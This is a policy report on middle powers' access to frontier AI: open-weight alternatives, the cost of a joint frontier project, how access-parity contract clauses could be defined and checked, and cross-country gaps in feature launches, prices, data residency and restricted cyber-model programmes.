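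AISI says the lag in hacking has stayed roughly the same since July, when it estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gave a slightly higher figure in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its index.

### Why the followers keep up, and what could stop them

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho 2026) examines how developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Followers can copy published methods and hire researchers, but so can the leaders. Followers gain more from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Ho tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs by a factor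 of several, but less than ten, which would explain why followers stay close without catching up.

Distillation works only while followers can use the frontier models. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects developers to try to stop distillation by checking customers more strictly and limiting access, since a developer can't recover its research costs if a rival copies its model within six months. If he is right, these restrictions would also make the open-weight alternatives worse, just as more countries needed them.

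### Open-weight models run at home

A country can start using an open-weight model at once. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that covering sensitive public uses would cost at most a few hundred million dollars, mainly for computers. Running costs can be low. In AISI's July tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. But the best open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes even if compressed to four bits each, far more than one AI chip can hold.

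The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this option replaces some dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing and a few Chinese companies. These companies could stop publishing new models, which would leave users with ageing ones. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Ho notes that Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed releases.

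Using Chinese open-weight models also carries risks. ORF Middle East (2026), a think tank, considers them good enough for most business work but warns that their training data remains secret and that users can't rule out hidden backdoors. It also expects US trade and security agencies to scrutinise countries that adopt these models widely, as they did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

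A government could choose an American open-weight model to avoid Chinese suppliers, but that model would be further behind the frontier. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### A shared model just behind the frontier

Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that middle powers pool money and talent to build an open-weight model "one or two tiers behind the frontier". The model would stop any one supplier from locking in the market and provide a fallback if the US government rationed access. They think this is probably affordable but do not estimate the cost. They note that private investors in China put $12.4 billion into AI in 2025, about a twentieth of the American total. As Brookings notes, that figure leaves out much of the Chinese state's funding, so it understates the cost of following the frontier.

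Leicht doubts that a follower could keep its costs low for long. It can save money by copying and distilling frontier models, but only while it has access to them. If it works independently, he thinks it will spend almost as much as a frontier developer, finish four months later and have few customers. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Leicht adds that a follower can't study or copy frontier models if Washington closes off access to them, and that importing the best models is cheaper if Washington leaves access open.

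This reasoning doesn't cover short interruptions. In June, the public lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks, and a government might want another model to use during a gap like that, even if it expects to resume importing. Leicht himself suggests elsewhere that European allies could keep a developer such as Mistral as a joint fallback. But Chinese open-weight models already provide a fallback, so a shared model is worth its extra cost only to governments that distrust those models or expect the supply of them to end.

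The US would probably oppose a follower that reliably published its model four months behind the frontier. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that this would give every dangerous capability to terrorists and hostile states on a fixed schedule. It would also leave US developers only four months to sell each model before a free alternative arrived.

### A joint frontier project

The most ambitious substitute is a new frontier developer owned by several countries. Before the June shutdown, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argued that mid-sized economies needed a partnership because they could not overcome the gap in computing power alone. Days after the shutdown, Leicht estimated that such a developer would cost roughly $500 billion over four years.

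| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres to run them, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff, including about 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each | $65 billion |
| Existing AI companies, bought for their staff and technology | $25 billion |
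| Rented and requisitioned computers until the new ones are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American AI agents to help with coding during the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items total between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be off by a lot, though he is fairly confident about the order of magnitude. At $125 billion a year, the project would cost less than a fifth of what Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest in 2026. Leicht thinks the project could spend less than they do because it would not have to serve billions of users at first.

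If all went well, the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch. Until then, it would need American chips and probably American coding agents, and the US government could block both. It could also pressure members through trade or intelligence sharing, or offer one of them a private deal to leave. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He proposes that members commit their money at the start, with no way to withdraw it.

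Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen, and he still prefers to bargain for access to American models. He would support the project if political will appeared and Washington either blocked access deals or stopped exporting chips to allied data centres. By then it would cost more, since he estimates that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht's essay, guywj praises its honesty about the cost but worries that such an all-or-nothing price could become a case for doing nothing.

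## What would parity of access mean in a contract?

An access guarantee sets a minimum, such as a developer's promise that users in Japan will have a frontier model, whatever anyone else receives. Access parity is a promise about relative treatment, like a wholesaler's promise to a shop that no other customer will get better terms. It sets no minimum, so a developer could comply by giving nobody access.

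A developer that withdraws its best model worldwide breaks an access guarantee but not a parity clause. A developer that launches a model in the United States in March and in Japan in June breaks the parity clause, but it may still keep the guarantee as long as Japanese users have an older model that counts as frontier in the meantime.

A guarantee has to define "frontier". In *Cut Off*, Leicht proposes that countries supply energy to data centres in return for contractual guarantees "to always provide frontier capabilities". A contract that named Fable 5 would be precise but would lose value with each new release. One that promised the developer's best model on general sale would stay current, but it wouldn't cover a stronger model that the developer offered only through a limited access programme. A contract could also promise a model within a few points of the leader on a public index.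 The developer would then be in breach if a competitor's model scored far enough above its own, so it would probably refuse.

Most proposals combine the two promises. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that countries should seek guaranteed access "at least at parity with the US commercial market". In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report on Australia's options, Merchant (2026) asks for models as capable as those available inside the United States and a reliable supply of computing power in Australia for sensitive work. The supply of computing power is a guarantee, since Australia would need it regardless of what Americans had.

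### Parity with which Americans?

Commercial parity covers products on general sale. Under Leicht's version, if Fable 5 is on sale in the United States, it is also on sale in every country that has provided a data centre for Anthropic. He considers this a reasonable request because the US government would not let any American firm buy a model with few identity checks if it thought the model was very dangerous.

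Restricted-tier parity covers models that developers release only to selected organisations. Most American companies can't join Project Glasswing, so parity wouldn't entitle a Korean bank to Mythos 5 just because some American companies have it. The fair comparison is with an American bank of similar size and security, and the clause would have to promise the same admission test rather than admission. Leicht expects the US government to set that test, and expects it to cover a firm's cyber security, general security and ties to China. A rule about Chinese ties could be worded the same for everyone and still exclude far more Korean firms than American ones.

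Government parity compares a foreign government's access with that of US agencies. Leicht thinks it is much harder to negotiate because it involves national security. Under the June executive order, US agencies can get models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that models under review are to stay in high-security environments during that period. Full parity would give an allied government the same early access.

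Britain already has a small part of this. Anthropic says the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. But testing a model's safeguards is different from using it for a ministry's own work. Merchant wants Australian agencies to get new models on time, run them on classified systems and face no unreasonable restrictions on use.

Existing agreements with developers don't go this far. Britain's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each commit the company to deploying AI in government. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic covers safety work, economic data and forecasts of infrastructure needs. According to Merchant, even the stronger British agreements only partly deal with secure government use and set no conditions for the wider market. She wants new agreements to stop developers from giving Australian customers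 lower priority than American ones on capability, release dates or price.

### The terms of a commercial clause

"The same models on the same terms" is too vague to enforce. A usable clause would have to cover at least nine terms, and the parties would need a way to check each one. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* divides the risks to an importing country into worsening prices and terms, throttled supply, and a complete cut-off. The last column of the table shows which risk each term mainly addresses.

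| Term | What parity would require | How to detect a breach | Who holds the data | Main supply risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The same model at full strength, whatever its name | Run the same tests from both countries | The developer; outside testers can collect samples | Worse terms |
| Release date | Launch on the same day, or within a fixed number of days | Compare launch dates | Public | Throttled supply or cut-off |
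| Price | The same list price before tax, and the same discounts for similar customers | Compare price lists and audit large contracts | List prices are public; sellers hold the private contracts | Worse terms |
| Usage limits | The same allowance for the same plan | Send requests until the service refuses them | The developer; customers can see their own limits | Throttled supply |
| Priority in a shortage | Equal proportional cuts in both countries | Compare refusals and waiting times during the shortage | The developer and cloud companies | Throttled supply |
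| Features | The same tools and the same maximum length of input | Compare the products directly | Customers and public documents | Worse terms |
| Safeguard settings | The same treatment of identical requests | Send harmless test requests from both countries | The developer; outside testers can collect samples | Worse terms |
| Data handling | The same retention period and the same choice of domestic storage | Compare the terms and audit the storage | The developer and cloud companies | Worse terms |
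| Notice of withdrawal | The same warning and the same time to switch | Compare the times of notice and shutdown | Both parties | Cut-off |

Customers can check a launch date or a list price themselves, but not how a developer allocates its chips in a shortage. Slow answers in Sydney could mean that American customers come first, or that there is a local fault or a long connection to the data centre. A parity clause would therefore need an independent auditor with access to the developer's records, or at least an obligation to publish refusal rates and waiting times by country.

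A promise of the same model version is hard to check. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the United States will offer different countries different versions of the same AI systems, much as allies sometimes receive less advanced equipment in arms exports. But a fighter aircraft changes little after delivery, while a developer can change a hosted model's abilities, tools or monitoring at any time. A test done at signing would soon be out of date, so the parties would have to repeat it.

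Safeguards can also change which model a customer gets. Fable 5 notifies users when it hands a request to Opus 4.8, so testers could count how often this happens in each country. Suppose the safeguards block 5 per cent of harmless programming requests from the United States and 8 per cent from Canada. Testers would need to send a little over 1,000 such requests from each country to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Developers might object that repeated testing looks like an attempt to get around the safeguards, so the contract should authorise it.

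Identical terms on data can affect customers differently. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it admits that the policy has hurt it with customers. A firm whose national law or client contracts forbid such retention can't use the model, even though the same rule applies to American firms. Where data is processed also matters. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need data centres in their own region to meet legal requirements. An American bank can easily have its data processed in the United States, so a Japanese bank might reasonably ask for processing in Japan.

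### What parity leaves uncovered

The mildest risk Leicht describes is that the developer behaves like a difficult software vendor, raising prices or no longer supplying the full-strength model. A parity clause protects foreign customers from this only if Americans get better terms. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic let subscribers on most paid plans use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week. After that, they had to pay for it with usage credits. The company announced the same rule for users everywhere, so a parity clause would have given a foreign subscriber no grounds for complaint. Leicht's remedy for this risk is competition, and he advises countries to ensure that their data centres and software can work with more than one developer's models.

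Parity is more useful against throttling, because a developer short of chips has to decide whom to serve first. Leicht recalls a proposal to give Americans first refusal on American chips and suggests that US firms might one day become "buyers of first resort" for AI output. A parity clause would forbid the developer from giving US firms that priority, but it wouldn't help if the developer cut everyone's supply by a third. An importing country would still need several suppliers in several places, as Leicht recommends, or a guarantee of a fixed amount of computing power.

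A complete cut-off breaches parity only if Americans keep access to the model. Leicht doesn't think a country can entirely escape the risk of a cut-off. He suggests a fallback model shared with allies, as well as secure domestic data centres, with matching contracts, for the most sensitive uses.

### How much a six-week delay costs

Merchant asks for "timely" releases, but a developer could argue that a six-week delay is timely. Suppose each new model leads the field for 17 weeks before its successor arrives, and the developer releases each one abroad six weeks late. Foreign customers still use each model for 17 weeks, but for the first six weeks of every cycle, or 35 per cent of the time, their American competitors have a better one.

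A delay of a given length does more harm when new models are released more often. If successors arrived every ten weeks, a six-week delay would leave foreign customers without the leading model 60 per cent of the time. A clause that caps the delay in days therefore protects them less as releases speed up, and one that caps it as a share of the release cycle is hard to apply because nobody knows when the next model will arrive. Requiring a simultaneous launch avoids both problems, though the clause would need an exception for delays caused by the importing country's own rules.

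Another way to measure the loss is to compare the delay with the model's lead over free alternatives. The latest estimate put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the closed frontier. On that figure, a six-week delay would use up 45 per cent of the time before a customer could download an equally capable model.

Neither percentage estimates lost income, which would be small for a manufacturer that changes its processes slowly and much larger for a company looking for flaws in its own software.

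### Equal prices with lower limits

A developer can charge everyone the same price and still leave foreign firms worse off. In another invented example, an American and a German engineering firm each pay $10,000 a month for the same model, but the American firm can run 1,000 design tasks a week and the German firm only 600.

The German firm pays two-thirds more per task. If a bid requires 3,000 tasks, the American firm finishes in three weeks and the German firm in five. If the German firm can buy a second subscription, it can catch up by paying more, so the lower limit works like a price increase. If the limit applies to the whole company, as it may for customers who use an API, the firm can't catch up by paying more. A parity clause that mentioned only price would not cover either case.

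Even the same usage limits can be worth more in some places than in others. In March 2026, Anthropic doubled its limits for two weeks, except between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). Someone working from nine to five had the higher limit for three of those eight hours in New York or London, six in San Francisco and all eight in Tokyo. The offer happened to favour Japan, but a developer could as easily reduce limits during Asian office hours. To detect such differences, the parties would have to compare what customers can use during their own working day.

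Limits also change with the developer's supply of chips. When Anthropic agreed to take over the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 300 megawatts, it doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, for most paid plans and stopped reducing them at peak hours for individual subscribers. A contract that specified a number of requests would soon have been out of date. A more durable term would require that a foreign customer's limit never fall below the American limit for the same plan, and might also guarantee a minimum quantity.

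### Did the June directive breach parity?

The answer depends on the level of parity and on whether one looks at the directive's wording or its effect. Suppose an allied country had already secured commercial and restricted-tier parity, and a guarantee covering both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Point in time | Commercial parity (Fable 5) | Restricted-tier parity (Mythos 5) | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
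| 12 June, by the directive's wording | Breached, as it barred only foreigners | Breached for the same reason | Breached |
| From 12 June, in effect | Kept, as nobody had the model | Kept until 26 June | Breached |
| 26 June, after the US-only release | Kept, as Fable 5 was still unavailable to all | Breached | Breached |
| 1 July, after the restoration | Kept | Unclear | Kept for Fable 5, unclear for Mythos 5 |

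The 26 June release to a list of approved US organisations is the clearest breach in practice. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were to get the model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that the recipients included government agencies, so the release would have breached government parity as well.

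A developer could defend itself by choosing a different comparison. On 30 June, Glasswing's foreign members and some of its American members were still waiting for Mythos 5. A British member was worse off than a listed American organisation but no worse off than an unlisted one, so the clause would have to specify which to compare it with. The sensible comparison is between organisations that do similar work, such as a British and an American electricity grid operator, and on that basis the release was unequal.

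Access was fully restored only for Fable 5. On 1 July, Anthropic announced that access to both models was back, but did not say whether this included foreign Glasswing members. The next day, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models, although work on extending Glasswing abroad had resumed.

Leicht calls the withdrawal of Fable 5 a "red herring" in the debate about parity. The model was withdrawn for everyone, so British customers had no less access than American ones. He sees commercial parity as insurance against a different event, in which the US government allows a model on the American market but keeps it from customers elsewhere. He thinks this is unlikely when officials have serious security concerns, because they would keep the model from Americans too.

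The objection is that the government tried to treat the two markets differently. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that the effect was uniform only because Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality. Merchant concludes that the United States has the legal standing and the political will to give other countries less access than Americans get. Mayer Brown's doubts about the department's authority make the legal part of that conclusion less certain.

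Leicht is right about what happened to customers, but the directive weakens his prediction. Officials had a security concern, yet their order left Americans free to use the model. They may have preferred to stop everyone, but export controls apply to foreign countries and foreign nationals, so an agency that uses them against a dangerous model will restrict only foreigners. As long as Washington relies on this power, security concerns could divide markets in the way Leicht considers unlikely.

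Whether the next order affects all users equally depends largely on what developers know about them. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports that Anthropic has hired the identity company Persona to check users' ages. Proof of age doesn't establish citizenship, but a passport can show both. Even with an imperfect system, a developer could restore service to Americans first by starting with those whose nationality it had verified.

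A parity clause could treat any order aimed at foreigners as a breach, even if the developer withdrew the model from everyone. Developers would probably refuse to accept liability for the wording of a government order when they had cut off all customers equally. They might more readily agree not to restore a model to Americans before restoring it to the partner country. On 26 June, however, that promise would have kept Mythos 5 from the operators of American critical infrastructure until foreign organisations could have it too, which the US government would probably not have accepted. A weaker clause could require the developer to apply for export licences for the partner country's customers as soon as an order takes effect. The June directive would have allowed such applications, because it required a licence for foreign access rather than prohibiting it.

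## How equal is business and consumer access now?

In late 2026, a customer in London, Tokyo or Toronto can usually buy the same models on general sale as a customer in New York, often from the same day. But some features of those models arrive later outside the US. Europeans can wait weeks or months for tools that act on a user's computer or accounts. In most middle powers, OpenAI also does not offer to run ChatGPT on servers in the customer's own country.

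| Customer's location | ChatGPT data stored there | ChatGPT run there | Claude run in the region | Google's Spark agent, for top-tier subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes, from Anthropic or a cloud platform | From May 2026 |
| European Economic Area (EEA) | Yes | Yes | Through Amazon or Google | Not by early December |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Within Europe, through Amazon or Google | Probably not by early December |
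| Japan, South Korea, Australia | Yes | No | Through cloud platforms | From 14 July |
| Canada | Yes | No | Through Amazon only | From 14 July |

The ChatGPT columns apply to eligible organisations on enterprise and education plans. OpenAI groups Switzerland and the EEA (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) as one region.

### New models and new features

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in ChatGPT worldwide on 7 October 2026 for the main paid plans, and a day later for free users and the low-cost Go plan. The version a customer got depended on the plan, so a Plus subscriber in Germany or Japan got the same model as one in the United States.

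But between March and September, OpenAI left the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of at least seven other launches. Most were tools that work with a user's screen, files or connected accounts. OpenAI did not single out Japan, South Korea, Canada or Australia in this way, although users there did not get several products launched only in the United States. These included connections to bank accounts and health records, a job search with live listings, and a free version of ChatGPT for clinicians.

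| Product | First launch | Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | EEA and UK | Reason given for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Intelligence (Google) | 14 January, US | Three months | Still excluded in mid-April | Starting with a small group "to learn" |
| Computer Use in Codex (OpenAI) | 16 April | None | More than six weeks | None |
| Spark (Google) | 19 May, US | Eight weeks | More than 28 weeks | None |
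| Computer History (OpenAI) | 13 August | None | One week | None |
| GPT-6 in ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 7 October | None | None | No delay |

Spark had the longest delay. With the user's permission, this agent can use a browser and logged-in accounts to arrange appointments or start booking a flight. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) begins on 19 May. An early list of benefits for Ultra, Google's top subscription, marks Spark and at least five other items "US only". On 17 June, Google began offering Spark in most countries where its Gemini app works, but left out Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and most of Europe, among others. For four weeks, subscribers in many smaller markets had Spark while those in close US allies did not. On 14 July, Google opened it to Ultra subscribers everywhere except the EEA, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

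Further differences appeared as Google added features and cheaper plans. American subscribers to the Pro plan got Spark from 16 July. On 29 July, Google announced that Australian Pro subscribers would get it over the following weeks (*Introducing Gemini Spark*, 2026). In September, Google let Spark carry out tasks on websites, but only for Americans.

Google later renamed the product Tasks and made it free for adults in the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea. All but the United States had been on the June list of exclusions. On 3 December, Google extended it to 184 more markets, according to *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026). The expansion left out Europe, presumably including Britain, which Google had excluded at every earlier stage. Google said then, 198 days after the first launch, that it was working on a European one.

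Google's Personal Intelligence connects the Gemini assistant to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and search history. Google vice-president Josh Woodward announced it in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026) for paying subscribers in the United States. In *Google expands Personal Intelligence globally to all Gemini languages* (2026), Çıtak reported the wider release on 15 April, which still excluded the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

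OpenAI's documented delays were shorter. Computer Use lets its coding tool, Codex, operate other programs by seeing the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) promised the feature to EU and UK users "soon", but OpenAI was still excluding them when it added a Windows version on 29 May. *Now in Europe*, a later notice on OpenAI's community forum, announced the original and Windows versions in Europe, along with a Codex memory feature that was off by default there.

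Computer History, which records what a user does in selected apps and websites, took only a week to reach Europe. The file library took up to seven weeks. OpenAI also excluded European Pro subscribers when it launched its always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September. It named only the Pro plan in the restriction, so European companies on the Business Premium plan may have had access before individuals did.

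### Prices and usage limits

The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) reports that Europeans pay the same as Americans for Google's AI plans, which Google was promoting using Spark as a selling point. The Pro plan costs $19.99 a month. European subscribers therefore get less for the same money.

OpenAI bills web subscriptions in more than 60 currencies, including the euro, pound, yen and won, and warns that local prices may differ from the converted US price. In the United States, Plus costs $20 a month and the Pro plans cost $100, $200 and $500. *ChatGPT Subscription Price in India 2026*, an online buyer's guide, lists Plus at 1,999 rupees and Pro at 19,900. At 90 rupees to the dollar, those prices would be about 10% higher than the US prices of $20 and $200, though they may include tax.

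OpenAI also sells a cheaper plan, Go, which cost roughly $5 a month when it reached 16 more Asian countries in October 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Go plan access to 16 additional countries* (2025). Go is not equivalent to Plus. When GPT-6 arrived, Go subscribers got the same version as free users.

Software companies that use OpenAI's API must buy credits in dollars. If the won lost 10 per cent of its value against the dollar, a Korean company's bill in won would rise 11 per cent, while an American competitor's costs would stay the same. OpenAI would not have changed its price, so an ordinary parity clause would not protect the Korean company.

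Published usage limits mostly depend on the plan. In September, for example, OpenAI gave Plus subscribers up to three hours a day with its main voice model and $100 Pro subscribers up to 15 hours, and it listed no separate figures for any country. One exception was in Google's early list of Ultra benefits, which offered the highest limits for Gemini in Google Earth only in the United States.

### Where the data is stored and the model runs

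Storing a customer's data in its own country is easier than running the model there, which requires AI chips. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists ten regions where eligible organisations can store data, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. OpenAI promises local processing in only three regions: the United States, the United Arab Emirates, and the EEA with Switzerland.

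Britain therefore faces the same delays as Europe but lacks the local processing that Europe gets. A British bank can store its ChatGPT conversations in Britain, but it has no guarantee that they will be processed there. To have them processed in the European region, the bank would have to store them there too.

OpenAI began offering local processing to American and European customers in the same update, on 16 January 2026, according to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). It had offered local storage in Europe since February 2025 and in nine other countries since October 2025.

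OpenAI customers who choose local processing in the United Arab Emirates have to use older models. OpenAI runs only GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna there, without image generation or ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks. The restriction applies only to local processing, so an Emirati company can use newer models if it lets OpenAI process its data abroad.

Even in Europe, OpenAI's promise to process data locally covers only the work done on AI chips. OpenAI may do other work elsewhere, such as extracting text from a document or routing a request, and the promise excludes products still in testing. Organisations that buy ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's marketplace can store data in any of the ten regions, but OpenAI offers them local processing only in the United States.

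Anthropic's direct service favours American customers more clearly. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, API customers can choose to have their data processed only in the United States or anywhere, but it is stored only in the United States. US-only processing costs 10 per cent more, so a US bank with a $10,000 monthly bill at standard rates would pay $11,000 for it. A Japanese bank cannot buy Japan-only processing directly from Anthropic.

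A foreign firm that wants its Claude requests processed in its own region can buy access from a cloud company. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Amazon's platform for Europe, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region, and Google's for Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. According to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, customers can keep requests within the United States, the EU, Japan or Australia, but some models are cheaper if the customer accepts processing anywhere. Foreign customers can therefore come close to parity on where their requests are processed if they are willing to change supplier and perhaps pay extra.

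InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the data guarantees available to European customers using Claude through Amazon and Google did not yet extend to Microsoft's platform. Anthropic lists the European option there as coming soon. InfoQ also notes that the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that US companies hold abroad, applies to Anthropic wherever the model runs. A parity clause would not protect foreign customers from such demands, since American customers' data is subject to the same law.

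### Which delays could a parity clause remove?

Developers seldom explain why a product is late, and a single delay can have several causes. A company may hold a product back to test it while its lawyers study the local rules and its engineers look for spare chips.

Google chose for commercial reasons to try Personal Intelligence on a limited group of Americans first. A clause requiring simultaneous launches could have prevented the three-month wait in Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. Google might have complied by testing on small groups in several countries, or by delaying the US launch.

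Such a clause would do less for products that depend on local partners. ChatGPT can book restaurants worldwide through OpenTable, but through Resy only in the United States and Yelp only in the United States and Canada. Its finance product gets credit scores from the American credit bureau Experian. OpenAI would have to build new connections to offer British users an equivalent, and it might reasonably refuse to delay the American version until then. A workable clause would probably cover models and general features, but not services that rely on partners in each country.

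A shortage of computing power may have slowed the spread of agents, which can use a lot of it because they can keep working for hours after the user has left. Neither Google nor OpenAI gave this reason for the delays in the table. The shortage more plausibly explains why so few countries have local processing. Equal treatment would not add chips in Japan or Britain, so those countries would need a guarantee of local capacity, perhaps as part of a data centre agreement.

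The importing country's own rules are the most disputed cause. The Next Web reports that Apple's rebuilt Siri assistant will not launch in the EU with the new iPhone software, iOS 27. Apple, which does not develop a frontier model, has publicly blamed the delay on European regulatory demands that rival assistants get the same access to the phone as Siri. The European Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors. It rejected all of Apple's proposals, including an 18-month rollout.

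Apple could launch Siri in the EU if it gave rivals the access the Commission demands, but it objects to what that would require. Whether the EU or Apple caused the delay depends on whether the demand is reasonable, and a parity clause could not settle that.

Google has given no reason for withholding Spark from Europe. It has agreed with the Commission to let rival assistants on Android phones reach functionality comparable to its own by July 2027. The Next Web points out that rivals in Europe can't compare their access with that of an agent Google does not sell there. This could give Google a reason to wait, but no direct evidence shows that this is why it waited.

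EU competition law also cannot explain the whole pattern, because Google left out Britain, Switzerland and Nigeria too, and the Digital Markets Act applies in none of them. Data protection law is a somewhat better explanation, because Britain and Switzerland have privacy laws similar to the EU's, and many of the delayed products read emails, photos or activity on a computer. OpenAI's decision to switch off Codex memories by default in the EU, Britain and Switzerland is consistent with this. Without an explanation from the companies, this remains an inference.

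If a parity clause excused delays caused by local law, a developer could blame the law for any delay unless it also had to give evidence. A useful clause would require the developer to name the rule causing the delay and explain what would allow a launch. Google would then have had to release Spark in Europe or give a legal reason for the delay, and regulators could have responded.

US government restrictions have so far had little lasting effect on what is on general sale. Fable 5 returned within three weeks in July, and the limits on GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks. According to Chicago Policy Review, close allies are likely to negotiate for better models and shorter delays once Washington starts ranking countries by capability. The commercial differences in access in late 2026 do not appear to follow such a ranking. Google's *Gemini's Personal Intelligence now in the Arab World* announced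 Personal Intelligence for subscribers across the region, but Google had left Britain, one of Washington's closest allies, out of the April expansion. A developer's promise of parity could correct such a commercial decision, but it could not override a government order.

### Subsidised subscriptions

In May 2026, Malta and OpenAI launched a scheme that gives Maltese citizens and residents a free year of ChatGPT Plus after they complete a University of Malta course on AI. The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's first partnership of this kind with a national government. Quartz (2026) adds that Maltese citizens living abroad qualify and that participants need an official electronic identity.

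A year of ChatGPT Plus costs $240 at the American price. The reported terms fix the plan, price and duration, but they do not oblige OpenAI to supply Malta after the year ends, so the deal is a subsidy rather than an access guarantee. Users would then have to pay, return to the free version or hope the government negotiated an extension.

The offer also lets OpenAI decide what Plus includes. Between May and October, OpenAI moved Plus subscribers from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and then to GPT-6, so Maltese users benefited from each upgrade. But OpenAI reserves ChatGPT's strongest reasoning setting, which uses GPT-6 Astra, for the more expensive Pro plans, and it could move other features to those plans too.

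The subsidy does not give Malta parity either, because Malta is in the EEA and its residents face the same delays as other Europeans. In July, OpenAI announced that Plus subscribers would soon be able to build websites with a new tool called Sites, but it excluded the EEA from the launch. Maltese residents with free subscriptions therefore had to wait, as did paying subscribers in Germany.

OpenAI also subsidises education and research directly, sometimes only in North America. It offers students in the United States and Canada $100 in Codex credits. In October, it invited laboratories at American universities to apply for up to 30 free ChatGPT seats for up to a year, with separate approval required for its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. Another offer, worded more broadly, gives verified academic researchers a free workspace for up to five people for 12 months.

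Britain's memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover the use of AI in government. They do not promise British businesses and consumers the same products, prices or launch dates that Americans get.

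## Who gets into the limited access programmes?

Anthropic and OpenAI supply their strongest hacking tools only through limited access programmes, which admit only users that the developer has vetted. A promise to sell a Korean bank the same products as an American one does not help the Korean bank if only the American bank is admitted. During 2026 the US government also gained a lot of influence over admissions, and much of the foreign access that Anthropic announced in early June seems to have stalled until at least September.

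### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in early April 2026, and about 50 partners used the Claude Mythos Preview model to search their own software for weaknesses. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many partners also use the model to write patches and check new software before releasing it.

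Anthropic picks organisations whose software many people depend on. For most members, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A large phone company or a maker of widely used hospital software might qualify, but a mid-sized manufacturer would not, whatever its country. Before getting the model, new members must also meet security requirements, which Anthropic did not list when it announced the June expansion.

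By late November, Anthropic was taking applications through two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. The newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, differs from the version on general sale, Fable 5.2, only in its safeguards, as was the case with the first Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test of scientific research on which these safeguards lowered the score only slightly, from 75.3 per cent for Mythos to 74.6 per cent for Fable. A foreign company that uses AI for engineering or office work therefore loses little by staying outside the programmes, but one that wants to simulate attacks on its own network loses much more.

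Money is not the main barrier. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, which is 68 per cent less.

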